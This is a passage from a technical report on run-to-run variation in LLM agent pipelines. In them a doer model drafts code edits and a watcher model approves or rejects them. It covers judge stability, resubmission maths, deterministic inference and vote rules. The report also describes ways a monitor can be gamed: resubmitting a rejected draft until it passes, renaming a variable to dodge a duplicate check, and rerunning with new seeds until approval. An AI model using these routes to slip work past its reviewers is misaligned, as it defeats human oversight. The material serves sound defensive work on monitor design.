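A stage absorbs a difference if it gives the same output for both versions. For example, if two edits differ only in the name of a variable and a test suite returns "pass" for both, the difference goes no further. A revision can also absorb a difference. If the doer in run 1 had restored the delivery charge correctly, both runs would have ended with an approved edit that does the same thing. *Sherlock* reports a similar effect in its experiments, where later agents often corrected faults from the middle of a workflow.

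The new variable name is more likely to affect a watcher that reads the code than to affect a test suite, because the watcher calculates its probabilities from text that includes the name. The change will rarely matter if the watcher is almost certain of its verdict. But if "reject" is the only alternative to "accept" and the probability of "accept" falls from 51% to 49%, the verdict at temperature 0 changes to "reject".

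The watcher's decision can amplify a small difference between runs, because a slight shift in probability can change whether it accepts or rejects a draft. An accepted draft goes to the overseer, while a rejected one goes back to the doer, which reads a critique, writes hundreds of new tokens and may call more tools. Each of these steps gives the runs another chance to diverge. Actions that the pipeline cannot undo, such as sending an email, make the difference permanent.

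Absorbing differences is not always good. A test that checks only for the crash would pass both first drafts in the table, and a watcher that accepts everything would absorb every difference.

### Wording, path, result and verdict

Two runs can differ in four ways:

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Queens, New York" or "New York City" |
| Path | The agent searches one file or a whole directory |
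| Final result | The edit drops the delivery charge or keeps it |
| Verdict | The watcher or overseer accepts or rejects the work |

Differences in wording are the most common kind and are often harmless. Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City, so both versions in He's test are correct. Runs can also take different paths to the same result, for example when one agent finds the faulty function on its first search and another on its third.

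In Yuan and colleagues' data, wording could vary widely with little change in overall accuracy. For the model whose texts differed on over 90% of the problems in BF16, accuracy on the same test had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point across the 12 settings. More answers may have changed than this figure suggests, because an answer that became wrong in one setting could cancel out another that became right.

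On AIME, a math competition test, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 points. The test has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. The 9-point figure also includes variation from changing the hardware and batch size, so repeated runs in a single setting might vary less.

Comparing verdicts doesn't reliably show whether two runs produced the same work. If the watcher in run 1 had overlooked the missing delivery charge and the overseer had trusted its verdict, both runs would have ended in approval, but only one shop would still charge for delivery. Someone who compared only the approvals would call this pipeline consistent, but a good watcher should have given the two drafts different verdicts because one was wrong and the other right.

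## How large is the variation, and what does it do to an approval?

A model's average score can stay almost the same between runs even when many individual results change. Someone choosing a model may care mostly about that average, but a shop owner waiting for one edit to the checkout page cares about a single result.

### Ten runs of the same coding agent

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much the results of whole agents vary between runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which automatic tests decide whether an edit works. They ran three open models in two agent programs, at both the recommended temperature and temperature 0. They ran each of these twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, making 60,000 attempts in total. The table gives the average share of tasks solved and its standard deviation across the ten runs, in percentage points.

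| Model | Agent program | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

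Within each setting, the best run scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. The standard deviation at temperature 0 was higher in four of the six comparisons and lower in none, although a builder would expect it to fall. With only ten runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter, so the individual increases may be due to chance. The number of tasks DeepSWE-preview solved also fell by between a third and almost half at temperature 0.

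Results on individual tasks vary more than these small spreads in overall scores suggest. At its recommended temperature in R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% every time. It therefore solved about 37% of tasks in some attempts but not others, although its overall score had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points.

### What an average of 80% can mean

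The two figures for five attempts are examples of pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent solves task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ on each independent run, then

pass@*k* = average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*

pass^*k* = average of *p*ᵢ^*k*

Researchers don't know *p*ᵢ, so they estimate both measures from recorded runs. Suppose an agent solves a task in 8 of 10 runs. Those ten runs form 45 pairs, and in 28 of them both runs succeeded, so the estimate of pass^2 for this task is 28/45, or 62%. Researchers then average the estimates over all tasks.

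An average of 80% could come from an agent that has an 80% chance on every task, or from one that always solves four tasks in five and never solves the fifth. One run over many tasks would give both agents about the same score, but five runs separate them:

| Agent | Average | All five runs succeed | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | 33% | 99.97% |
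| Always solves four tasks in five | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Real agents usually fall between these extremes. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, it would solve only 0.5% of tasks in all five attempts and 88% in at least one. It actually solved 15.5% in all five and 52.9% in at least one, so some tasks are much easier for it than others.

A model answering multiple-choice questions can come close to the second row. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked Llama 3.3 70B each question ten times at temperature 0.3. Its average accuracy was 80.5%. It answered 80% of the questions correctly in at least nine runs and gave the same wrong answer to another 18% in at least nine, so asking such a model again mostly produces the same mistakes.

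Smaller models were less stable. When Pinhanez and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%, but the share of questions it answered consistently fell from 79% to 50%. Most of these experiments limited the reply to three tokens, too few for the model to write out reasoning that could diverge before the answer.

Which of the two measures matters depends on how the runs are used. A team that lets an agent work unattended every night needs a high pass^*k*. A high pass@*k* is useful only if something can recognise the successful run, which is the watcher's job in a pipeline.

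In their introduction and conclusion, Bjarnason and colleagues give 24.9 percentage points as the largest gap between the optimistic and pessimistic measures, but DeepSWE-preview's gap is 37 points. Elsewhere they use 24.9 points for the largest gain from one attempt to five.

### Agents with tools that never vary

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) built ten simulated tools, such as a calendar and an email inbox, to separate the model's variation from that of its tools. The simulated tools always return the same output for the same input. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta attempted each of 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1.0.

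In one task, the agent has to find Alice's address and tell her that a meeting has moved to 3pm. Two runs might both look up the contact and then send an email, but word the message differently. Yagubyan measured these two kinds of similarity separately:

- Tool order: 1 minus the number of changes needed to turn one run's list of tools into the other's, divided by the length of the longer list. The average was 0.87.
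- Arguments: the share of the inputs to the tools that two runs had in common at the same step. The average was 0.69.

The final replies were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons. The similarity of the arguments was 0.52 for unclear requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", and 0.72 for the other tasks.

Similarity in tool order also predicted success. Combinations of model and task with a tool-order similarity of at least 0.90 were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Similarity in the arguments did not predict success. Yagubyan concludes that a team could use tool-order similarity to judge reliability without knowing the right answers.

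The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a run counted as correct only if it called every required tool. If an agent sometimes skipped one, its runs would be both less similar and less often correct. The scoring was more lenient about tool arguments, checking only key fields against expected patterns. Agents may also be both more consistent and more correct on easier tasks. A stronger test would score only the final result, for example whether Alice received the right message, and compare runs within the same task.

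Yagubyan also reports that 60% of the first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps. Easy tasks took about two tool calls on average and hard ones about three, so runs had few later steps in which to diverge.

### How often does a watcher change its verdict?

In both experiments, a fixed program scored the results, so none of the variation came from a watcher. To measure a watcher's variation, a researcher has to have it review the same draft repeatedly. Most available data comes from judges that compare two answers, which is a slightly different task from accepting or rejecting one draft.

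In the largest of these tests, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) generated the answers once and had each judge repeat every comparison ten times at temperature 0. Judges could pick either answer or declare a tie. The table gives the chance that two runs on the same comparison disagree.

| Judge | Arena-Hard (5,000 comparisons) | AlpacaEval 2 (8,050 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
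| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin flips. A reviewer can therefore give consistent verdicts on most drafts but nearly random ones on a few.

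All four judges ran on Google's cloud platform, which may have reused some stored replies, so Ayyagari treats the rates as lower bounds. The experiment did not test whether the verdicts were right, so Haiku's stability is not evidence that it was the best judge.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found much more variation in three open models that sampled their replies. In one test, which resembles an accept-or-reject decision, the judge labels a summary as consistent or inconsistent with an article. They ran each judge three times and measured its agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B.

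Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If half of a judge's labels were "consistent", chance disagreement would be 50%, so an alpha of 0.79 would mean that two runs disagreed on about 11% of summaries, and an alpha of 0.33 would mean about 34%. Choosing between two chatbot conversations was harder, and Qwen3-32B gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

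There is less evidence for code review. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), one model reviewed the same code changes five times, and only 27 of the known problems appeared in all five sets of findings. This fits Song's experiment, in which two sessions of the same model shared only about half of the errors they found. Two reviews can also reach the same verdict for different reasons, so a stable rejection rate doesn't mean the doer receives the same critique each time.

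### Order and wording are separate problems

A judge may also change its verdict because someone swaps the order of the answers or rewords the instructions. Even a judge that always gives the same verdict on identical input could have both problems.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1.0. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority for that pair. About a third of the pairs had no such verdicts, while for 28% of pairs, more than 20% of the verdicts went against the majority.

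However, the order of the two answers was random in each trial, so a judge that always chose the first answer would contradict itself about half the time, even with no randomness in the model. Yagubyan found a preference for the first answer in GPT-4o mini, so the 13.6% probably mixes order bias with ordinary variation. This figure is also a different measure from Ayyagari's, which compares pairs of runs.

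A cleaner design repeats the comparison several times in each order and measures the disagreement within each order. Ayyagari did this on 80 prompts in a pilot study. Haiku's disagreement rate was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the same model won overall in both orders. But one of the two models compared was clearly stronger, so the pilot provides little evidence about order effects between closely matched answers.

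When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested, although some of those majorities may have been narrow enough to change by chance. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026) tested five tools that revise code in response to review comments, and so act as doers rather than watchers. Editing the code without changing what it does reduced the tools' consistency by up to 45.3%.

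### Resubmitting a rejected draft

Variation in a watcher's verdicts becomes a weakness if a rejected draft can return unchanged. A developer might press "run again", or the doer might ignore the critique. In Yang and colleagues' pipeline, the answer stayed the same after two thirds of the useful critiques. If such a doer is in a loop with a watcher that doesn't remember its earlier verdicts, the same draft gets another chance of approval.

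In the earlier example, 80% of drafts are correct, and the watcher rejects 70% of wrong drafts and 5% of correct ones. Suppose that its verdicts on the same draft are independent from one run to the next. A wrong draft has a 30% chance of passing one review, but its chance of passing at least one of three reviews is

1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%

Almost all correct drafts pass within three attempts too (1 − 0.05³ = 99.99%), but most of them would have passed the first time. Of 1,000 drafts, 800 correct and 200 wrong, the following numbers get through:

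| Submissions allowed | Correct drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Share of accepted work that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 60 | 92.7% |
| 2 | 798 | 102 | 88.7% |
| 3 | 800 | 131 | 85.9% |
| 5 | 800 | 166 | 82.8% |
| Unlimited | 800 | 200 | 80.0% |

With enough attempts, every draft passes and the gate has no effect on the quality of the work. Requiring several checks to accept the same draft makes approval harder, because a single rejection removes it.

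The result is better if the doer writes a fresh draft after each rejection. Suppose every draft has an 80% chance of being correct, whatever the task. Each attempt then has an 82% chance of being accepted, and 92.7% of accepted drafts are correct, no matter which attempt produced them. After up to three attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, 921 correct drafts and 73 wrong ones have been accepted, and 6 tasks remain unfinished.

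This advantage disappears if the doer always solves four tasks in five and never solves the fifth. Every fresh draft for an unsolvable task is wrong, so the chance that at least one of three will be approved is the same 65.7%, and accepted work is again 85.9% correct. A builder therefore can't judge from the 80% average whether retries are safe, and needs the agent's results on repeated runs of the same tasks.

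The watcher's verdicts are unlikely to be fully independent either. Suppose it always catches 100 of the 200 wrong drafts, never catches 20, and accepts the other 80 half the time. It still accepts 60 wrong drafts on the first review. After three submissions it has accepted 90, and accepted work is 89.9% correct. The additional 30 all come from the 80 drafts on which its verdict varies, since it accepts the 20 on the first review and never accepts the 100.

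If the watcher always gives the same verdict on the same draft, resubmission changes nothing, and accepted work stays 92.7% correct. A watcher as stable as Gemini in Ayyagari's test would be close to this. If the verdict were an even coin flip on 12.5% of the wrong drafts and fixed on the rest, about 69 wrong drafts would get through in three submissions instead of 60. This is a rough guide, because judging between two answers at temperature 0 may be more or less stable than reviewing code. None of these experiments tested accepting a draft if any of several verdicts approved it, so the resubmission figures are calculated, not measured.

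A pipeline can store each rejection with its draft and refuse to review an identical draft. A doer could get around this by renaming a variable or rewriting a comment.

### Dividing the variation between doer and watcher

When a whole pipeline approves an edit on one run and rejects it on the next, its operator needs two comparisons to find the source of the difference. The first compares repeated reviews of the same draft, where only the watcher can vary. The second compares reviews of different drafts for the same task, where both the doer and the watcher can vary.

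Take the same example, with an 80% chance of a correct draft on every task and independent verdicts. Two reviews of a correct draft disagree 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), and two reviews of a wrong draft 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Averaged over all drafts, this is

0.8 × 9.5% + 0.2 × 42% = 16%

If the doer writes a new draft for each run, each run has an 82% chance of acceptance, and two runs disagree 29.5% of the time (2 × 0.82 × 0.18). The watcher alone accounts for 16 of those 29.5 points, a little over half, and changes in the draft account for the rest.

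The same error rates can produce a different division:

| Doer | Watcher | Same draft reviewed twice | Whole pipeline run twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | Independent verdicts | 16% disagree | 29.5% disagree |
| 80% chance on every task | Fixed verdict for each draft | 0% | 29.5% |
| Always solves four tasks in five | Independent verdicts | 16% | 16% |

In the second row, all the variation comes from the drafts, so a more consistent watcher would not help. In the third row, it all comes from the watcher, because the doer's drafts for a given task are either all correct or all wrong, even if their wording differs.

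To estimate these rates, a team could collect four drafts for each of 50 tasks and have the watcher review each draft three times, which takes 600 reviews. The team should compare drafts only within a task, because differences in difficulty between tasks would otherwise look like variation between runs. It should also keep the watcher's instructions and the order of the material the same.

This covers only the first round. After a rejection, the critique affects the next draft, so the two sources of variation mix. A team can separate them again by saving one draft with one critique and asking the doer for several revisions, each starting from that saved pair.

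The large experiments measure variation in agents and judges separately. Bjarnason and colleagues let the agents vary and scored them with tests, while Ayyagari had varying judges score fixed answers. Neither experiment shows how much of a complete pipeline's variation comes from the agents and how much from the judges. Adding their figures together wouldn't show this either, because they use different models and tasks.

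### Comparing two reviewers

If each reviewer receives newly written drafts, one may get easier errors than the other. Suppose two reviewers both have a true recall of 0.7, and each reviews a different set of 48 wrong drafts, the number in Tanveer's experiment. Their measured recalls would differ by more than 18 percentage points about one time in 20. If both review the same 48 drafts and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, that threshold falls to about 15 points. Even then, 48 drafts are too few to detect a small difference.

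Each reviewer also needs several runs, because a single run can be misleading. In Song's experiment, the same model found almost twice as many planted errors in one new-session run as in another. Repeated verdicts on the same draft also show how often a reviewer contradicts itself.

More runs do not replace more drafts, however. Ayyagari used a single run of Gemini to rank ten models on Arena-Hard, and six of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate. Removing all of the judge's randomness left the number at six, because the uncertainty came mainly from the limited number of prompts. The choice of judge mattered more than a rerun. Gemini and the two Sonnet judges disagreed about the order of 18 to 29% of model pairs, although some of this disagreement may come from answers cut off by a length limit.

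*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini repeat its judgments ten times on 200 examples per task. The average scores were stable enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but their uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring ranks.

A comparison of final accuracy needs more runs than a comparison of verdicts, because the doer's revisions add variation of their own. Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs each of two systems needs:

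*n* = 2·((1.96 + 0.84)·σ/Δ)²

σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs, and Δ is the difference to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference of size Δ. With σ = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per system, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

These numbers assume 500 tasks. With 100 similar tasks, σ would be about 2.2 times as large, and detecting the 2-point difference would take about 45 runs. The formula covers only variation between runs on the same tasks. Even with thousands of runs, a team could learn only which reviewer does better on those 100 tasks, and the order might change on others.

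## How can the variation be reduced or put to use?

A builder can make the model's calculations repeatable, move as many decisions as possible into ordinary code, or let the model's answers vary and compare several of them. One pipeline can do all three at different points.

### One fixed order for every sum

Batch-invariant software removes the variation that comes from the batch by adding the numbers for each request in a fixed order.

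Attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, is the hardest part of the model to fix. A GPU may split 1,000 earlier tokens into four chunks of 250 in one batch and two chunks of 500 in another, which changes how the total is rounded. Thinking Machines kept the size of the chunks constant instead of their number. With chunks of 256 tokens, the GPU always splits the 1,000 tokens into three full chunks and one of 232.

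Making each routine batch-invariant is not enough, because serving software has several routines for the same calculation and chooses one according to the batch. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that two such routines can round the same sum differently. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source servers, solve this by keeping one conservative routine for each operation. Detent keeps the fast routines and fixes only the few values that determine the choice between them.

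### The cost in speed

Making inference deterministic can slow it down. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' deterministic software took 42 seconds for a job that standard vLLM finished in 26. The same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's new deterministic mode.

Later measurements under heavier traffic are less favourable. Xin and colleagues ran two models on four GPUs and compared the time per token with each server's standard mode. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The most extreme ratios come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. Detent took 1.01 to 1.22 times as long, but only after tuning for the kind of traffic it would receive. When tuned for other traffic, it could take up to four times as long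 as with the right settings. Xin and colleagues developed Detent, so they have an interest in the comparison.

Other designs keep the fast routines and control their inputs. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a repeatable shape so that the routines add numbers in the same order each time. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape, and reports that this adds 5.4 to 6.9% to the running time, whereas vLLM's deterministic mode more than doubles it.

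Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, object that the deterministic modes slow down every request on the server. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable reply, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their system generates tokens at full speed and then recalculates them in blocks of a fixed shape. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. This check adds work only for requests that need repeatable replies.

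### Where repeatable inference is available

In 2026, repeatable inference is mainly an option for teams that run open models themselves. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as a beta feature for certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips and lists the models its developers have tested. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* supports three attention programs and also covers temperatures above 0, where each request carries its own seed. Xin and colleagues found that seeded replies in this mode still changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method. The model developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it uses batch-invariant calculations throughout training and inference, with what it calls minimal overhead.

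Companies that sell access to their models promise less. OpenAI's 2023 guide, *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, offers a "best effort" but no guarantee. Each reply carries a fingerprint that changes when OpenAI updates the serving system, but according to Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, replies can vary even when both the seed and the fingerprint match. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the company's newer interface has no seed setting.

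Even on a team's own server, results match only while the setup stays the same. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) obtained identical results after holding constant the chip type, software versions, number format and number of GPUs sharing the model.

### A repeatable watcher can still be wrong

Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school-level word problems at three levels of server load. In SGLang's standard mode, the load changed the text of 790 replies and the final answer to 33 problems. In the deterministic mode, the load changed no text, but the model gave the same 84 wrong answers every time, and its accuracy of 93.6% was about the same as in the standard mode.

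A watcher in this mode accepts the same wrong drafts on every run. If it would accept a particular wrong draft in 30% of reviews at temperature 1, a fixed seed makes it either always accept that draft or always reject it. A harmless edit, such as renaming a variable, can still change the verdict. To find out how fragile the verdicts are, a team has to make such edits and review the drafts again, because repeated reviews of an unchanged draft would always agree.

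### Fixing the program around the model

An agent's tools, instructions and routing can also vary, and a builder can fix many of these without changing how the model runs. Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, a Salesforce engineering post, describes a refund agent. When an engineer testing it wrote "my very valid and very verified email", the agent took this as proof of identity and prepared the refund.

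Mui recommends a fixed graph of steps in which code controls the important transitions. For example, the refund step can start only after a verification function has returned "success", so nothing said in the conversation can trigger it. Within a step, the model can still phrase its questions freely. Mui suggests asking how much subjectivity each step can tolerate, from none for checking an identity to a lot for politely requesting an order number.

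AWS's *Predictable task execution* recommends giving each agent one narrow task and a fixed output format, and keeping numbered versions of prompts and settings. It also recommends sending actions to a person based on how risky and how easily reversible they are. Both pages are advice from companies that sell such systems, and neither measures how much variation these steps remove.

Under this advice, the checkout pipeline would use structured verdicts and handle routing in code. If three watchers review an edit in parallel, the program should wait for all of them and sort their critiques into a fixed order.

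The pipeline also needs a fixed model version. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 24 November the name `chat-latest` started pointing to a newer model, and that such updates will continue. A watcher that calls `chat-latest` may apply different standards from one week to the next even if nobody has changed the pipeline. Naming a specific version prevents the switch to a newer model, but the provider can still change the hardware and software that run it.

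### Record and replay

A pipeline can replay a run from its log even if the model would answer differently a second time. To do this, it has to store the exact text sent to each model, the model version and settings, every reply, and every tool call with its result. On replay, a program returns the stored replies and results instead of calling the models and tools. Someone investigating the missing delivery charge can then see what the watcher read and how it answered, without needing the same mistake to happen again.

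Replay also lets a team change one part at a time. For example, the team can load the stored draft, critique and test results, call a new watcher, and compare its verdict with the old one. But if the new watcher accepts a draft that the old one rejected, the recording has no overseer's reply to that draft, so the rest of the pipeline has to run live. Stored tool results are limited in the same way, because a test result for one edit is no evidence about a different edit. The replay program must also block real actions, or it might send an email or a payment again.

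A faulty or dishonest operator could have altered the pipeline's log. Deterministic inference allows an independent check because, as Xin and colleagues note, anyone with the same setup can run a request again and compare the output bit for bit. A match confirms that the model produced the verdict.

### OpenCodeReview

*OpenCodeReview* (2026), published in August with code from Alibaba, describes a code-review agent with less freedom than most. It fixes the process at three points:

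1. Rules choose the files and the criteria. When a developer proposes a set of changes, a program removes unsuitable files, such as generated code, and matches each remaining file to a written checklist. The same changes always lead to the same files and checklists.
2. A separate agent reviews each file with six tools, for example to read a file or search the code. The tools return a limited amount of text, the agent cannot run arbitrary commands, and it must stop after 30 rounds by default.
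3. A second call to the same model examines the comments. It sees only the changed lines and may delete a comment that these lines contradict. It cannot add or rewrite comments, and if its reply is unreadable, all the comments stay.

Only the first of these steps is strictly deterministic. In the other two, a model still chooses what to look at or delete, within narrower limits. Fixed rules can also miss the same thing every time. For example, the program skips any file whose changes would fill more than 80% of the model's context window, so a very large change to one file never gets a review.

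The evaluation used 200 real sets of changes in ten programming languages, with 1,505 comments that experts had verified. A language model judged whether each new comment raised the same concern as a verified one. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model, the results were:

| | OpenCodeReview | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that matched a verified one | 33.9% | 7.2% |
| Verified comments found | 20.0% | 28.9% |
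| F1 | 25.1% | 11.6% |

Across six models, OpenCodeReview had F1 scores from 17.9 to 25.1%. Claude Code scored 10.9 to 14.1% with five of these models, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 8.4% with GPT-5.5. OpenCodeReview used 5 to 15 times fewer tokens than Claude Code.

OpenCodeReview's advantage comes from making fewer unsupported comments. In the table, Claude Code found more of the known problems but wrote 4,580 comments. A developer who has to read every comment would probably prefer OpenCodeReview, while a pipeline with a good filter behind the reviewer might get more from Claude Code. Some unmatched comments may describe real problems the experts did not list.

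The evaluation in *Determinism over Non-Determinism* does not test the claim in the paper's title. The paper reports five runs of the judge but no repeated runs of the reviewers, so the results don't show whether OpenCodeReview's comments vary less. It also credits the deletion step with the higher precision without comparing the system with and without that step. This comparison would be worthwhile because Song found little benefit from giving the same model a clean context. The paper calls non-determinism in tasks like code review "a design failure", yet it also describes agents based on language models as inherently non-deterministic.

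### Combining several verdicts

Where some variation remains, a pipeline can ask for several verdicts and apply a rule to them. Three reviews allow these rules:

- Reject if a majority objects.
- Reject on any objection. This is the same as requiring unanimous acceptance, unless a reviewer may answer "uncertain", which blocks unanimity without being an objection.
- Reject only if all three object.
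- Average the reviewers' scores and accept the draft if the result reaches a threshold.

Take a watcher with *s* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.05, and suppose its three verdicts on a draft are independent. The chance that at least two of them reject a wrong draft is

3·0.7²·0.3 + 0.7³ = 78.4%

The same sum with 0.05 in place of 0.7 gives a 0.7% chance of rejecting a correct draft. Under the any-objection rule, a wrong draft passes only if all three reviews accept it, so the rule catches 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% of wrong drafts. It also rejects 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of correct ones.

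The table adds the results for correlated verdicts, using Han's formula with ρ = 0.3 for correct and wrong drafts alike.

| Rule | Wrong drafts rejected, independent | Wrong drafts rejected, correlated | Correct drafts rejected, independent | Correct drafts rejected, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 70% | 70% | 5% | 5% |
| Majority objects | 78.4% | 73.2% | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| Any objection | 97.3% | 90.5% | 14.3% | 10.8% |
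| All three object | 34.3% | 46.4% | 0.01% | 0.8% |

As the verdicts become more correlated, the second and third repeat the first more often, so every rule for combining them performs more like a single review. The majority vote then catches only about 3 points more errors than one review, despite using three times as many reviews. Rejecting on any objection still catches about 20 points more, which suits work where a missed error does serious harm and an unnecessary revision takes little effort.

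Averaging scores can give weight to one strong objection. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 average 0.67, so a threshold of 0.7 rejects a draft that two of the three reviewers rated highly. This works only if the reviewers use the scale similarly. If one reviewer's scores range from 0 to 1 and the others' stay between 0.7 and 0.9, the first reviewer's scores will determine the result in most cases. A builder should choose the threshold by testing it on drafts whose correctness is known.

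Combining verdicts in stages can lose information. Suppose nine reviewers work in three groups of three, with 2, 2 and 0 acceptances. Two of the three groups have a majority for acceptance, although only four of the nine reviewers accepted the draft. If each group passes on its count instead of its verdict, the final result matches a direct vote.

### Disagreement as a signal

The pipeline can send split votes to a stronger check or a person instead of settling them all by a rule. In the independent example, with 800 correct and 200 wrong drafts, the three reviews disagree on 240 drafts, of which 126 are wrong. If a person reviewed these 240 and always decided correctly, about 5 wrong drafts would get through, compared with 43 under a majority vote.

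With ρ = 0.3, the person would receive only 168 drafts, but the three reviews would unanimously accept about 19 wrong ones. Correlation makes the results look more certain and keeps more mistakes from reaching the person.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates when this becomes a serious problem. In its model, nine workers vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is normally wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, they all rely on the same flawed evidence, such as a wrong search result, and most of them are wrong. A verifier with a 2% error rate can check about a quarter of the votes. The table shows how often the final verdict is wrong under different methods of choosing which votes to check.

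| Each worker's error rate with flawed evidence | No checks | Check close votes | Check at random | Check where the expected benefit is highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

Close votes here are those that end 5–4 or 6–3. Checking them beats random checking in the first row and loses to it in the second. The model's formulas explain the reversal, because they give the chance that the majority is wrong for each result:

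| Vote | Wrong if the error rate is 80% | Wrong if the error rate is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26% | 21% |
| 6–3 | 11% | 4% |
| 9–0 | 10% | 24% |

When the evidence is good and each worker is right 80% of the time, all nine vote correctly only 13% of the time (0.8⁹). When the evidence is flawed and each is wrong 90% of the time, all nine vote wrongly 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Flawed evidence is rare, but it produces unanimity so often that almost a quarter of unanimous verdicts are wrong. Most checks on close votes go to 6–3 results, which are nearly always right.

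The verifier also needs its own evidence. If it is always wrong when the workers' evidence is flawed, checking every vote in the 80% case gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly higher than with no checks.

These are exact calculations on synthetic votes, made without a language model. Real workers differ in skill, and nobody knows in advance how often they share flawed evidence. This makes it worth checking a sample of unanimous verdicts as well as the close ones. Recording which sources each agent used also helps, because ten agents that cite the same web page provide much less support than their number suggests.

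### Remove the variation or use it?

Debugging is the clearest case for removing variation. If a developer changes the watcher's instructions and the verdict changes, the developer of a repeatable system knows the new text caused it. Without repeatability, the developer has to run both versions many times to find out. An auditor who has to reconstruct one decision also needs repeatable results. Thinking Machines rejects as "defeatism" the view that a little more randomness does no harm in systems that are already probabilistic, because that attitude can hide real faults.

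Gond and colleagues accept this for testing, evaluation and auditing, but argue that other work benefits from variation. They give no measurements of that benefit, but two earlier results are consistent with it. DeepSWE-preview solved many more tasks in five attempts than in one, and two sessions of the same model found more of Song's planted errors than one session did. Both gains depended on variation, because identical attempts or reviews would have added nothing.

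However, a final check has to recognise the successful attempt, as in Gas Town, and a second review also adds incorrect comments.

Seeds remove much of the conflict between variety and reproducibility. On a server with deterministic inference, a builder can run five attempts with different seeds and get varied results that anyone can reproduce later. The builder can also keep the model at the temperature its developers recommend, which can avoid a drop in performance like DeepSWE-preview's at temperature 0.

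The pipeline should choose the seeds in advance, for example by calculating them from the task number. Otherwise, a developer could rerun the review with new seeds until the draft passes. That approval would be reproducible, so an audit that only repeated the final review would find nothing wrong. To detect the reruns, auditors would need a log that includes the rejected attempts.
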